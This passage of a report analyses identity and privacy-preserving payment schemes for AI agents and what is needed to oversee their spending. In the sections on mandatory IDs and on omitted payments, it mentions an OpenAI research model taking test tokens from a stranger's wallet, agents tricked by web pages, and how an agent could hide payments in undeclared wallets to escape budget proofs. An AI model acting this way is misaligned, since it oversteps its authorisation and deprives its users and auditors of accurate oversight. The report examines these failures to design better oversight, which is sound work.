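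The same paper proposes certificates for claims about the agent itself, such as how much autonomy it has or how it handles sensitive information. Bad certificates may be worse than none. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. There is evidence that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

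A host or an intermediary can't say what the user wanted the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user sign a statement of this. The heart-monitor company's owner would log in with an identity provider, such as Google, and register her agent there. She would then sign a delegation token, a small file that refers to the provider's records of her and the agent. The token states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a seller can check whether she has cancelled it. The law service would verify the token before dealing with the agent.

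South and colleagues connect this with the law on human agents, under which people can be bound by a deal that their agent only appeared to have authority to make. With a token, the seller doesn't have to rely on appearances, because the token can prove that the owner let her agent spend $20 on research. It can't prove that she wanted a particular article, since an agent that a web page has tricked still has a valid token.

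For companies, the chain of signatures can start with a public register. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the codes that regulators around the world use to identify companies. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) describes how a treasury officer with a digital credential for their role could issue another credential to a payment agent. A linked credential would list what the agent may do, and a supplier could follow the signatures from the agent to the officer to the company. Other software would check sanctions lists and spending limits at the time of payment. This is a concept for a pilot, and it wouldn't help private individuals who shop through an agent.

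GLEIF doubts that agents need a universal identity of their own, at least in the near term, because it is more important to know whose authority they act on, for how long and under what controls. This seems right for payments, especially if a company creates agents that exist for only a few minutes. But GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion, which makes company identifiers the important part.

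Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has handled real purchases since December 2025, according to GLEIF. Developers register their agents' public keys in a directory that Visa hosts, and the agents sign their web requests. Merchants can check the signatures themselves or leave this to a company such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains that Cloudflare looks up the key, verifies the signature and confirms that the request hasn't expired (the example request is valid for an hour). Cloudflare also checks that nobody has recently used the same random number, and that the request has a label for browsing or paying.

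Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent tell a merchant whether the shopper already has an account there, VentureBeat reports. A shop could then recognise a customer who is only comparing prices. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* offers merchants a way to recognise "Visa-approved" agents but doesn't explain what approval requires. A valid signature therefore shows that Visa listed the agent, but not that the agent is reliable. The protocol's first version covers Visa's own network, and Visa is working with Coinbase to make it compatible with x402.

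*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes ERC-8004, the public registry on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Anyone can get an agent number from a program on the blockchain without approval. The number comes as a token that its owner can sell. The owner can link to a file describing the agent and name a wallet for receiving payments. The program requires a signature from any newly named wallet, so nobody can claim a stranger's, but it doesn't check whether the file is true or the agent exists. An agent that buys things can also pay from a wallet that isn't in the registry.

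A second ERC-8004 registry collects reviews of agents, and a third is for independent checks of their work. Stricter designs such as ERC-8126 add verification and a risk score from 0 to 100. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards made directly for AI agents were final.

| Proposal | Who issues the ID | Who checks it | What it proves | Voluntary? |
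| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues, 2024 | Hosting company | Services, other agents, investigators | Which instance acted | Yes, though governments could require it at some services |
| Chan and colleagues, 2025 | Whoever confirms the identity, such as an intermediary | Sellers and other agents | That a person or company stands behind the agent | Yes, unless a platform requires it |
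| South and colleagues | User, with an identity provider | The service that the agent uses | That the user gave the agent certain powers | Yes |
| ERC-8004 | A program, for anyone who asks | Anyone who wants to | Who owns the entry and which wallet it names | Yes |
| Visa's protocol | Visa lists the developer's key | Merchant or Cloudflare | That a listed agent sent the request | Yes, but merchants may block other agents |
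| GLEIF | An authorised company representative | Suppliers and payment firms | That a verified company gave the agent certain powers | Yes |

### What happened when anyone could register

ERC-8004 started on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers all 173,473 registrations and 155,300 reviews made on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May. The researchers also downloaded the files the registrations linked to and looked for related x402 payments.

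| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
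| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The share of working agents may be even lower than 3% to 15%. The study's abstract calls these services live, but its main count includes any registration whose file lists a service. Of the 98,702 registrations with a usable description, 77.3% shared just 50 texts.

People may reserve a number before their agent is ready, so an empty registration isn't necessarily fraudulent. But 92% of the Ethereum owners who later added a missing link did so within a day, so most of the remaining entries will probably stay empty. Nearly half of Ethereum's registrations came from 446 transactions that each registered several agents. Some of the largest registrants are platforms that act for other people. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent numbers on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses.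 It may therefore be hard to tell who runs an agent from the address that first registered it.

A large number of registrations doesn't show that there are many working agents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analyses 386,665 ERC-8004 identities, but *Agent-to-Agent Finance* reports that a study of early registrations by Mafrur and Khusumanegara found little activity behind most of them. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves out the registry for independent checks because it contains almost nothing, so that registry is of no help yet.

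The reviews are very easy to manipulate. ERC-8004's program can return the average of an agent's ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating can move the average to any target t:

new rating = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero, and the program would accept it because its limit is a 39-digit number. A cap of 100 would prevent this, but people could still add perfect scores, and the median agent would need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. Adding that rating costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the median agent had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could link to it.

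The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves users to choose which reviewers to trust. New users have little basis for choosing, and the services that are supposed to rate the reviewers don't exist yet. The program stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by using a new wallet.

The researchers flagged reviewers as coordinated if their money could be traced to the same first source. That source could be an exchange or a platform, so sharing it doesn't prove coordination. The payment evidence is stronger. During the study, 93.8% of reviewers on Base made no USDC transfer of the kind x402 uses, so they can't have paid any agent that way. Many of the flagged reviewers also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated.

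Even honest registrations are often of little use for tracing payments. A payment leads to one agent only if it goes directly to a wallet that no other registered agent lists. Of 669 reviews on Base that included an x402 payment's random number, 668 led to the same address, a shared account that holds buyers' money until the work is done. The ledger entry for the deposit doesn't show which agent the money was for.

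*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends hiding inactive registrations and requiring each review to refer to a real payment or task. The review requirement would make fake reviews more expensive, but honest reviewers would have to publicly link their address to a purchase, unless they could prove cryptographically that they had paid without revealing which payment was theirs.

### The case for and against mandatory IDs

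Voluntary IDs leave out many of the operators that investigators most want to find. A law could require every agent to have an ID that leads to a responsible person or company, if necessary through an intermediary. If an agent then flooded a website with requests, the site's owner would know whom to contact, and the agent's host could shut it down everywhere so that each site wouldn't have to block it. An exchange could total the payments made by each operator's agents. Merchants could also more easily tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. Today a shop that blocks all bots may turn away customers.

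IDs could also make permanent tracking possible. If the heart-monitor company's agent shows the same ID to the medical database, the law service and the travel site, all three can combine their records, even if each payment comes from a new address through a shielded pool. The ID could also link the agent's activity across blockchains and card payments. Chan and colleagues compare this to the way websites use cookies to track people, and warn that governments could force hosts to reveal who is behind an ID. Delegation tokens carry a similar risk, because the identity provider may see which services an agent visits. If sellers check with the provider whether a user has cancelled a token, the provider learns of another visit each time.

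Better design would prevent much of this tracking. South and colleagues mention giving each service a different pseudonym for the same agent, and some credentials can prove that an agent has an ID without revealing it. A law that only requires every agent to have an ID would not guarantee either protection.

Small developers may have trouble getting an ID. A student who runs an agent on a laptop, for example, has no host to issue one and may struggle to get one from a card network. Chan and colleagues fear that such people could be locked out of services or forced to use a hosting company. They suggest following the model of Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically gives websites free security certificates. This would make IDs easier to get, but it wouldn't show that an operator is trustworthy. Let's Encrypt only confirms that someone controls a web address, so a scammer can get a certificate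 too. If an ID is supposed to show that someone has vetted the operator, somebody has to pay for the vetting. ERC-8004 avoids that cost, but its registry is full of placeholder entries.

The most obvious objection to requiring IDs for agents is that criminals won't register. They can run an agent with no ID, or with a stolen or borrowed one. When OpenAI's research model took test tokens from a stranger's wallet, the blockchain required only a valid signature, and a law on agent IDs wouldn't have changed that. A stolen ID can also make an honest operator look guilty, which is why Chan and colleagues say that an ID shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation. A universal requirement might therefore mostly produce records about law-abiding people.

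Criminals who use AI agents still need services such as banks and phone companies, and those services can ask for an ID. Chan and colleagues would start by requiring IDs where agents can do the most damage, such as services that move large sums or contact people, rather than everywhere. If banks and phone companies gave registered agents better access, honest operators would have a reason to register, and nobody would have to inspect people's laptops. An agent without an ID could still exist, but it would have trouble doing much. Chan and colleagues would even let unregistered agents use these services, with limits.

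Such limits work only if it is hard to start again under a new name. Suppose a phone company allows an agent 2,000 calls a day with an ID and 20 without. A scammer who wants to make 10,000 calls a day needs either 5 IDs or 500 unregistered accounts. The limit is a serious obstacle if each account requires a separate phone contract, but it hardly matters if an account requires only a new wallet. The company could set a combined limit for all unregistered agents, but then a single abuser could use up everyone's share.

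The service also has to recognise agents that pretend to be people. In 2024 Chan and colleagues suggested the puzzles that websites use to detect bots, but only as an interim measure, since they expected that AI might learn to solve them. Without a reliable test, a service that wants IDs from agents may have to ask all its customers to prove that they are human, and people would then lose some of their privacy.

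Sellers also have different incentives. A company that sells five-cent queries gains little by turning away anonymous customers, and a competitor would accept them. Banks and some cloud companies already know who their customers are, so an agent ID would mainly show them which of a customer's agents had acted. Requiring IDs at these companies seems reasonable, provided the customer's name stays with the company or an intermediary. A registered agent could still rent servers and let an unregistered one use them, but investigators would then have a person to question.

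## Proving facts about a private payment, and opening it when needed

A phone company that asks an agent for an ID may only want to know that someone reliable has checked the operator. Selective disclosure lets the agent show this one fact and hide everything else. In some systems, the agent proves the fact mathematically, without anyone opening a record. In others, each payment carries a sealed record that an auditor or a group of authorities can open later. A proof covers only what somebody thought to ask at the time, while people who open a sealed record can use it to answer questions that come up years later. It therefore matters a lot who can open the record.

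### A verified operator without a name

A signed statement such as "the holder of key K works for this company until Friday" shows every seller the same key, so sellers can compare records and track the agent. An anonymous credential prevents this. Suppose a bank checks an operator and signs a list of facts containing the operator's name, the word "checked" and an expiry date. The agent keeps the signature hidden and sends each seller a zero-knowledge proof that it has the bank's signature on a list that includes "checked" and hasn't expired. Every proof looks different, so two sellers can't tell they dealt with the same agent. David Chaum, who invented blind signatures, described the idea in 1985.

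Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes using anonymous credentials to limit how many requests each agent makes. Thousands of agents may run on one company's computers, so a website that blocks those computers to stop an attack also blocks the company's honest customers. Instead, each customer's agent gets a credential with a one-time number and a counter. Each request uses up the number, and the site replies with a new credential whose counter is one lower. If the site could see the counter, it could give one customer an unusual value and recognise it on the next visit. A design called Anonymous Credit Tokens therefore hides the counter, and the agent uses the kind of range proof that hidden payment amounts need to show that enough is left.

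Speed is not much of an obstacle. Cloudflare's server took 1.8 milliseconds to check a hidden counter, and the agent's message was about 1,900 bytes long. Another design, the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential, took 0.74 milliseconds and 288 bytes, and an agent can use it at many sites at once. But nobody can cancel it, so a thief with a fresh credential for 1,000 requests can make that many at every site that accepts it.

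Both designs also require the site to hold the issuer's secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at sites behind Cloudflare. A bank could not safely give its key to thousands of sellers, because any of them could then issue credentials in its name. Some versions let anyone check a credential without the secret key, but they are somewhat less efficient.

A more basic limit is that the credential doesn't show who is using it. A verified operator can lend it to someone the bank would have turned away. If the agent then does harm, the seller doesn't know whose credential it used, and when the system works as intended, the bank can't tell either. So an anonymous credential can help keep agents out or slow them down, but it can't identify who is responsible for what they do.

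### Proof that the money isn't stolen

An honest user of a mixer has trouble showing that they aren't the thief who also uses it. *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance* (Buterin, Illum and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy called Privacy Pools. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, Jacob Illum works for Chainalysis, and another co-author develops Privacy Pools.

It works like Tornado Cash, except that the user also names a second tree containing only some of the deposits and proves that their deposit is in both trees.

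Suppose the heart-monitor company and four others have each deposited $100, and everybody knows that one of the five deposits came from a theft. The four honest users each choose a list of deposits that leaves out the stolen one. The thief has to choose a list that includes it, so everyone can see which withdrawal is the thief's, but nobody can tell the other four apart. Self-interest is enough reason for the honest users to do this, because exchanges and sellers are more likely to accept their money.

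Few people would compile such a list themselves, so Buterin and colleagues expect specialised providers to publish them. A provider could add every deposit after a week unless it turned out to come from a theft or a sanctioned address. It could also accept one small deposit per verified person per month. A nullifier computed from the person's identity and the month would reveal a second attempt without revealing who made it. This monthly limit could stop people from splitting a payment, which the travel rule's threshold can't do, as long as one person can't get two identities. Or a group of banks could list only their own customers' deposits, so that a withdrawal would prove that some bank in the group had checked its owner.

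A bank may still want to know exactly where a customer's money came from. The customer can prove this by using a list with only one deposit on it, but the bank might then pass the proof on. Buterin and colleagues suggest that the customer instead prove that at least one of three statements is true: the money came from this deposit, the person making the proof is the bank, or the proof is more than ten seconds old. The bank receives the proof within ten seconds and knows that it didn't make it, so the first statement must be true. Anyone who sees the proof later can't tell from it where the money came from.

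Like Tornado Cash, Privacy Pools hides only where the money came from, so an agent's purchases over x402 stay public.

### Who keeps the approved list

Buterin and colleagues imagined users choosing among many lists, but the version of Privacy Pools that runs on Ethereum uses only one, kept by a company called 0xbow. L2BEAT's *Privacy Pools*, an assessment by a site that examines blockchain projects, explains that 0xbow screens depositors' addresses and can approve a deposit, refuse it, or remove it later. Every private withdrawal has to use the latest list, which 0xbow can replace without notice. On 11 March 2026 it published a list that matched no deposits, and for two hours nobody could withdraw privately. 0xbow also removed every deposit of fxUSD, a stablecoin, from the list for 13 days.

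0xbow can't keep depositors' money, because they can always withdraw it to the address it came from, though this shows everyone whose it is. But 0xbow could expose a user by publishing a list with only their deposit on it, because the next withdrawal would have to be theirs. L2BEAT advises users to check the list's length before they withdraw, and not to rely on the website's count, which comes from 0xbow. Most people won't bother, but an agent's software could check before every withdrawal.

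A list compiled honestly can also be wrong, especially about recent thefts. The best evidence comes from Railgun, which checks deposits against lists of known criminal money. In *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked up the results for 37 addresses that thieves had used to put money into Railgun in three documented cases. Railgun had flagged no deposits from 28 of them, every deposit from seven, and only the later deposits from the other two. It doesn't recheck old deposits. Three cases are not many, but investigators had written publicly about these thefts, and lists can hardly do better with thefts that nobody has reported.

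Privacy Pools handles late discoveries better if the stolen money is still in the pool, since the thief has to use the latest list to withdraw it. Once the money has left, the old proof stays valid. A cautious seller can ask for a new proof against an updated list, and an honest payer can make one if they have kept the secret from their deposit. An agent that deletes old secrets to save space would leave its user unable to provide that proof. EthSystems' *Proof of Innocence (Association Set Proofs)* notes that people who give no proof may look guilty, even if they just have a slow computer or a bad connection.

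A longer wait before approval would catch more thefts, but agents' users often want the money soon, and 0xbow usually approves deposits within hours.

*zkMixer* (2025), a design for another mixer, describes how a thief can also defeat a list of stolen deposits by going through the pool twice. The thief withdraws the money to a new address without a proof of innocence, then deposits it again from there. The second deposit isn't on the list, so the thief can now withdraw it with a valid proof. The list's keepers could add all money that has ever come out of the mixer, but the list would then include honest users' money too. 0xbow's approach is less exposed to this trick because each deposit needs approval, and 0xbow may ask people who bring money from Tornado Cash for a further proof about it.

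*Proof of Source of Funds* (2026) warns that thieves can also attack the list by sending stolen money to honest accounts, much as someone sent ether from Tornado Cash to celebrities after the US sanctions. The list's keeper then has to exclude honest users or accept some stolen money. Automatic screening also makes mistakes. Fu and colleagues built a program that looks for laundering patterns, such as withdrawal addresses with almost no history, and 95.76% of the transactions it flagged in tests belonged to known laundering cases. If 0xbow used such a program, roughly one in 24 of the transactions it blocked might be innocent.

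### Staying within a budget

A user or an auditor may care more about how much an agent has spent than about where its money came from. The total can be checked even when the individual amounts are hidden, because adding the commitments to those amounts gives a commitment to their sum. A commitment to an amount v has the form vG + rH, where r is a secret random number.

Suppose the heart-monitor company's agent has a monthly limit of $500 and makes three hidden payments of $120, $200 and $90. The auditor sees three commitments and no amounts, and does the following:

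1. Add the three commitments. The result is 410G + (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)H, a commitment to the total of $410.
2. Subtract it from 500G. This leaves 90G − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)H, a commitment to the unspent $90.
3. Ask the agent for a range proof that the unspent amount lies between 0 and 511.

The auditor can do the arithmetic without knowing that the numbers are 410 and 90. The agent can make the range proof because 90 fits into nine binary digits (001011010). If it had spent $620, the unspent amount would be −$120, which would wrap round to a number with far more than nine binary digits, so the agent couldn't make the proof.

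Each payment also needs its own range proof, to rule out negative payments that would lower the total. A proof with too few binary digits can reveal how much the agent has spent. Seven digits are enough for 90, but the auditor would learn from a seven-digit proof that at most $127 is left and the agent has therefore spent at least $373.

The auditor also mustn't be able to ask for as many proofs as they like. An auditor who asks whether the total is at most $250, then $375, then $437, and so on can find the total to the dollar with only nine answers. The user should fix the dollar limit and the date of the proof in advance.

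Sellers might also want proof that the agent's budget covers a purchase. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes how an agent can prove that its user has authorised it to spend at least $500 without revealing the actual limit. That is enough for a single purchase, but the agent could show the same proof to ten sellers and owe them $5,000 in total, so the proposal also has a wallet program on the blockchain check each payment against the user's rules.

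It is uncertain how well such proofs would work for agents that make thousands of purchases. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Aegis as the first proposal for agents to prove they follow a policy while keeping their data private. It adds that Aegis's developers never measured how long the proofs take, and instead ran a simulation that drew the times at random from a plausible distribution.

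### Payments that the proof leaves out

Now suppose the agent also paid someone $300 from a second wallet. It has spent $710 in total, but its proof about the first three payments is still correct, because a budget proof covers only the commitments the auditor knows about. To prove that it made no other payments, the agent would have to show that it controls no other wallet. No cryptography can do that, because any program can create a new wallet in a fraction of a second.

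This omission problem affects every technique here. A clean deposit in Privacy Pools doesn't prove that the agent's other money is clean, and an auditor who can read one wallet learns nothing about the agent's other wallets. Omission is also the most important failure when an agent is misbehaving, because an agent that wants to hide a payment will choose a wallet nobody has asked about.

The user can narrow the gap by controlling the signatures. In Wang's AESP, a separate module, not the agent, holds the private key and the budget counters. The module reads each payment directly instead of relying on the agent's description. Wang acknowledges that the guarantee fails if the agent can reach the signing functions by another route. It also doesn't cover a key that the agent made itself.

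Controlling the money works better. If the user put $500 into the declared wallet and $90 is left, the payments the agent reports have to add up to $410. The agent can still move $50 to a secret wallet, but the $50 will be missing from the declared wallet, and the user can ask what it bought. However many wallets the agent has, it can't spend more than the user gave it unless it gets money from somewhere else. The OpenAI research model did this when it took test tokens from a stranger's wallet. An agent that sells its own services or receives donations also has money that the user's accounts don't show.

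A third source of evidence is whoever the agent buys from. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that buy access to AI models through an intermediary, which charges by usage. Today the intermediary can read every question and answer. In TrustedARI it sees only encrypted text, and the agent reports its usage with a zero-knowledge proof that the figure comes from the AI company's genuine reply. This prevents the agent from underreporting and the intermediary from overcharging. Preparing a private request adds 0.19 seconds of computing and 0.58 megabytes of data. If an agent also bought through a second intermediary, the first would have no record of those purchases.

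### Keys for an auditor

The simplest way to open private payments is a viewing key, which lets someone read a wallet's payments but not spend its money. Umbra's viewing number does this for incoming payments. In Zcash, a full viewing key shows outgoing payments too. The heart-monitor company's owner could keep such a key for her agent's wallet and give a copy to her accountant.

With a viewing key, she doesn't have to decide in advance what to ask. If she notices a $3 payment to an unfamiliar seller, she can see when it happened and whether there were others like it. A budget proof would have shown only that the total was within budget.

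The drawback is that she can't take the key back. Her accountant can go on reading the wallet for as long as the agent uses it, and so can anyone who steals the accountant's copy or forces the accountant to hand it over. She wouldn't notice, because reading leaves no trace on the ledger. Using a new wallet every quarter would limit the damage to three months of payments. Disclosure can be narrower on Starknet, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. wublock reports in *weekly project updates* that Starknet's STRK20 system screens users before they enter a private pool and can disclose information about particular users, transfers or periods.

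A viewing key works well when the user wants an auditor to see their payments, but it is of little use to police who suspect the user, since a criminal won't hand it over voluntarily.

### Splitting the key

A payment system could refuse any transfer that doesn't carry an encrypted record of the payer, payee and amount, so that investigators can always open a payment. *Tracing bad funds through shielded pools* lists encrypting every transaction's details as one way to deal with criminal deposits. The obvious danger is that whoever holds the key could misuse it. Threshold decryption divides the key among n authorities, so that any t of them can open a record together but any smaller group learns nothing.

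The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic method for splitting a key into shares in 1979. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 with each step to the right, its heights at one, two and three steps are 10, 13 and 16. Each of three authorities gets one of these numbers. An authority that knows only the height at the first step can't tell where the line crosses the axis. Any two authorities together know two points, which determine the line, so the first two can compute the key as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. If three authorities have to agree, the system uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only remainders, so that a single share leaves every key equally likely.

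The authorities should never put the key together, because whoever saw it could open every record. They can open a single record without doing so. If s is the key, the public knows S = sG, where G is the usual starting point on an elliptic curve. The payer picks a random number u, encrypts the record with hash(uS), and publishes U = uG. Since uS = sU, the authorities need sU to open the record. The first authority computes 10U and the second 13U, and they combine these as before: 2 × 10U − 13U = 7U = sU. This opens only that record. The payer also has to prove that the sealed record matches the payment, because otherwise a criminal could encrypt nonsense.

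*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar split for agents' identities in China. The state would verify the legal identity of the person behind an agent, but even the operator couldn't see that identity, and only a legal process could reveal it. In contrast, commercial identity systems for agents usually tie every action to a person and let the operator watch all the time.

Splitting the key makes theft much harder. Suppose there are five authorities, any three of which can open a record, and each has a 2% chance per year of having its share stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that three or more shares are stolen in the same year is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single key. But the thefts may well not be independent, because if all five authorities run the same software, one flaw could expose them all. And if three of them lose their shares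 in a fire or a botched upgrade, nobody can ever open the records.

Investigators also wouldn't always know which payment records to open. Suppose the police know someone who sells stolen passwords and want to find the buyers. The payee's name is inside the sealed records, so unless the police have seized the seller's own accounts, the authorities would have to open every record to find the right ones. A case like this would create strong pressure for mass decryption. Thefts are easier to trace because investigators have a starting point. *Proof of Source of Funds* describes a system called SeDe that begins with a known illicit transaction and follows the money from one hidden payment to the next, leaving unconnected payments closed.

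### Exposure when an agent uses too much

Some rules are simple enough to enforce without any authority. For example, a rate-limiting nullifier automatically reveals a user's secret if they exceed a limit. It relies on the same fact as Shamir's method, that two points are enough to work out where a line crosses the axis, while one point gives no information about it.

In February 2026, Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, proposed paying for AI models this way. A user deposits, say, $100 once and can then make thousands of calls that the provider can't link to the user or to one another. The user picks a secret k and registers a hash of it with the deposit. The calls use tickets numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. For ticket i, the agent's software computes

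a = hash(k, i),  x = hash(request),  y = k + a·x

and sends the provider the request, x and y, a nullifier made from a, and a zero-knowledge proof that everything is in order. Each ticket has its own line, with k as its height at zero and a as its slope. The provider sees one point on the line, which reveals nothing about k.

Suppose the secret k is 7 and the slope for some ticket is 3. A request with x = 2 gives y = 13. If the agent uses the same ticket for a second request with x = 5, it has to send y = 22. The provider notices the repeated nullifier and works out the slope, (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and then the secret, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Anyone who knows the secret can take the deposit.

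The proof also works as a budget proof. The price of an AI call depends on the length of the answer, so the agent reserves a maximum price for each call and gets a signed refund for what it didn't use. To use ticket i, it must prove that

(i + 1) × maximum price ≤ deposit + refunds so far

without showing its balance. With a $100 deposit, a maximum of $5 and an actual price of one cent, the agent can send 20 calls before it needs any refunds, and about 9,500 in all. The last $5 or so stays locked, because there must always be enough for a call at the maximum price.

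The penalty exposes the user's entire history. Someone who knows k can calculate the nullifier of every ticket the user ever used, so the provider can search its records and link them all. A thief or a cheat may deserve this, but an honest user could trigger it by accident. An agent reveals k if it crashes, restarts from a backup and uses an old ticket for a slightly different question. The same happens when two copies of an agent share a secret and don't coordinate their tickets. Repeating exactly the same request is safe because it gives the same point.

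The mathematics detects only overuse. It doesn't catch an agent that asks for instructions to build a weapon if the agent uses one ticket for one request. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit that the provider can destroy if a request breaks its rules. The user loses the deposit but stays anonymous. The provider can't keep the money, which removes one motive for false accusations, and each case goes on the ledger so that outsiders can see how often it happens.

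A former Hugging Face engineer who read the proposal pointed out that the provider could also use the length and timing of answers to group requests by user. They suggested replacing refunds with a few fixed price classes, which they estimated would cost an extra 20–40%. Another participant in the discussion under *ZK API Usage Credits* estimated a hundredfold increase, because some calls need over $5 in reserve while most cost about a cent. The same participant argued that partial privacy is still worth having, because if the provider links 80% of someone's requests, the other 20% stay anonymous and may be about something quite different.

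The provider collects its money only occasionally, to save on network fees, so a user could make nine calls, deliberately reuse a ticket, and claim their own deposit as the reward before the provider has collected anything. Nobody in the discussion had a settled answer to this problem, though freezing the deposit for a while after such a claim would probably help. The initial deposit is also public and may be traceable to an exchange account in the user's name.

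### Cost and use so far

| Technique | Cost | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous credentials | Under 2 milliseconds for a server to check one | A public demonstration and draft internet standards |
| Privacy Pools | 0.5% of a USDC deposit, then up to 10% for the relayer | In use since spring 2025 |
| Budget proofs | Only simulated, in the case of Aegis | Research designs |
| Viewing keys | Almost nothing | A standard feature of Zcash |
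| Threshold decryption | Mostly the cost of running the authorities | Research designs for agents |
| Rate-limiting nullifiers | One proof per request | A proposal, and a demonstration without the automatic exposure |

Privacy Pools has the best usage figures. DefiLlama, a site that tracks money in blockchain programs, reports that Privacy Pools held $9.25 million on 4 December 2026, close to its November peak. That was 1.3% of the money in the 55 privacy systems DefiLlama covers. Only $40,611 of the $9.25 million was on Base, where many x402 sellers take payment.

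An agent that needs USDC would have relatively few other depositors to hide among. L2BEAT counted 43 USDC deposits in 30 days, compared with 400 in ether. *Privacy in Public*, an earlier count by the blockchain data company Envio, found 2,320 different depositors in the main ether pool and 253 in the USDC pool. The fees are also high for small sums. On a $20 deposit, the agent's company would pay ten cents for screening and as much as $1.99 to the relayer, about a third of what the agent spent in a week.

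Viewing keys have a larger potential market. The Block's *From Aztec to Zcash* (2025) reports that the share of Zcash's supply in private form rose to nearly 25% in 2025. But few x402 sellers, if any, accept Zcash.

### The argument over exceptional access

Computer scientists and governments have argued since the 1990s about exceptional access, a built-in way for the authorities to read what is otherwise private. Using threshold decryption for payments would raise the same argument.

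Buterin and colleagues considered but rejected giving the police or risk-scoring firms a way to see the links between hidden payments. If private firms have this access, a few of them will dominate the market because nobody else can offer the same service. If a public body has it, people have to trust that body for as long as the system exists. A body that deserves their trust today may have different leaders in ten years. The access also gives people a reason to take over the institution that holds it, and a single break-in or mistake could expose everybody.

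Break-ins like this have happened before. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Greece took over the wiretapping function built into a phone company's equipment for police use and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

Supporters of split keys can reply that this objection applies to a single key. If a court, a data protection agency, an auditor and two independent bodies each hold a share, and three must agree, no single intruder or corrupt official can open anything. The authorities could also log each opening publicly, with the date, the legal grounds and the number of records. An honest authority would refuse to use its share until the log entry appeared. Outsiders would then notice if openings rose from 40 a year to 40,000.

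This protects well against theft and abuse by individuals. But three authorities who agree to cheat can open records without logging it, and the cryptography can't stop them. It also protects less well against a change of government, because a new government could replace the heads of all five bodies or order them to cooperate. Putting the shares in different countries would make this harder, but those countries would have to agree on what counts as a crime. ZKProof's *privacy and compliance striking a delicate balance* (2024), a report on a talk, lists who holds the keys and who defines the blacklists among the open policy questions.

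Blockchains make the problem worse because their records are permanent. A record sealed in 2026 will still be there in 2046, and whoever holds the shares at that point can open it. The authorities could use a new key each year and delete the old shares after, say, five years. With five authorities and a threshold of three, old records stay sealed if three authorities actually delete their shares, since the other two can't open anything between them.

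The benefit of exceptional access for agents in particular is less clear. A user who wants to check on their own agent can keep a viewing key, and a hosting company can do the same for the wallets it manages, so neither needs the five authorities. The authorities matter when the user is the suspect or is unidentified, but a criminal in that position can pay through an existing mixer that has no sealed records. Exchanges could refuse money from such mixers, which would push more people into the system with sealed records. That system would still hold a complete history of the purchases of everyone who obeyed the rules, mostly for a few cents each. This seems hard to justify for five-cent queries. The case is better for large transfers, which are fewer and matter more to investigators, and Buterin and colleagues expect people to disclose more about those.

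## What oversight of agent spending requires

How much of a private payment someone should be able to see depends on what they need the information for. Overseeing an agent's spending involves five tasks: preventing improper payments, detecting the ones that happen anyway, attributing them to whoever is responsible, stopping the agent, and compensating whoever lost money.

| Task | Least information needed | Who needs it | How soon |
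| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent | The proposed payee and amount, the limits, and the total spent so far | Whoever controls the wallet's signature | Before signing, usually within a second |
| Detect | A complete list of payments, and the instructions behind them | The user or operator, sometimes an auditor | Within hours or days, before losses build up |
| Attribute | A link from the payment to the agent, its operator and its user | The victim, a court or the police | Within weeks, though the records may have to last for years |
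| Stop | Which wallet, account or agent to block | The operator, a hosting company or the stablecoin issuer | Within seconds or minutes |
| Compensate | What the user authorised, the size of the loss, and who has to pay | The user, an insurer or a court | Within weeks or months |

The urgent tasks require hardly any personal information. A program can refuse to pay an unfamiliar address, and Circle can freeze a wallet, without knowing who owns either. Names are needed mainly for attribution and compensation, which can usually wait for a court order. None of the tasks requires the public to see every payment, although an open ledger helps when nobody with better access is monitoring the payments.

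### Separating the decision from the payment

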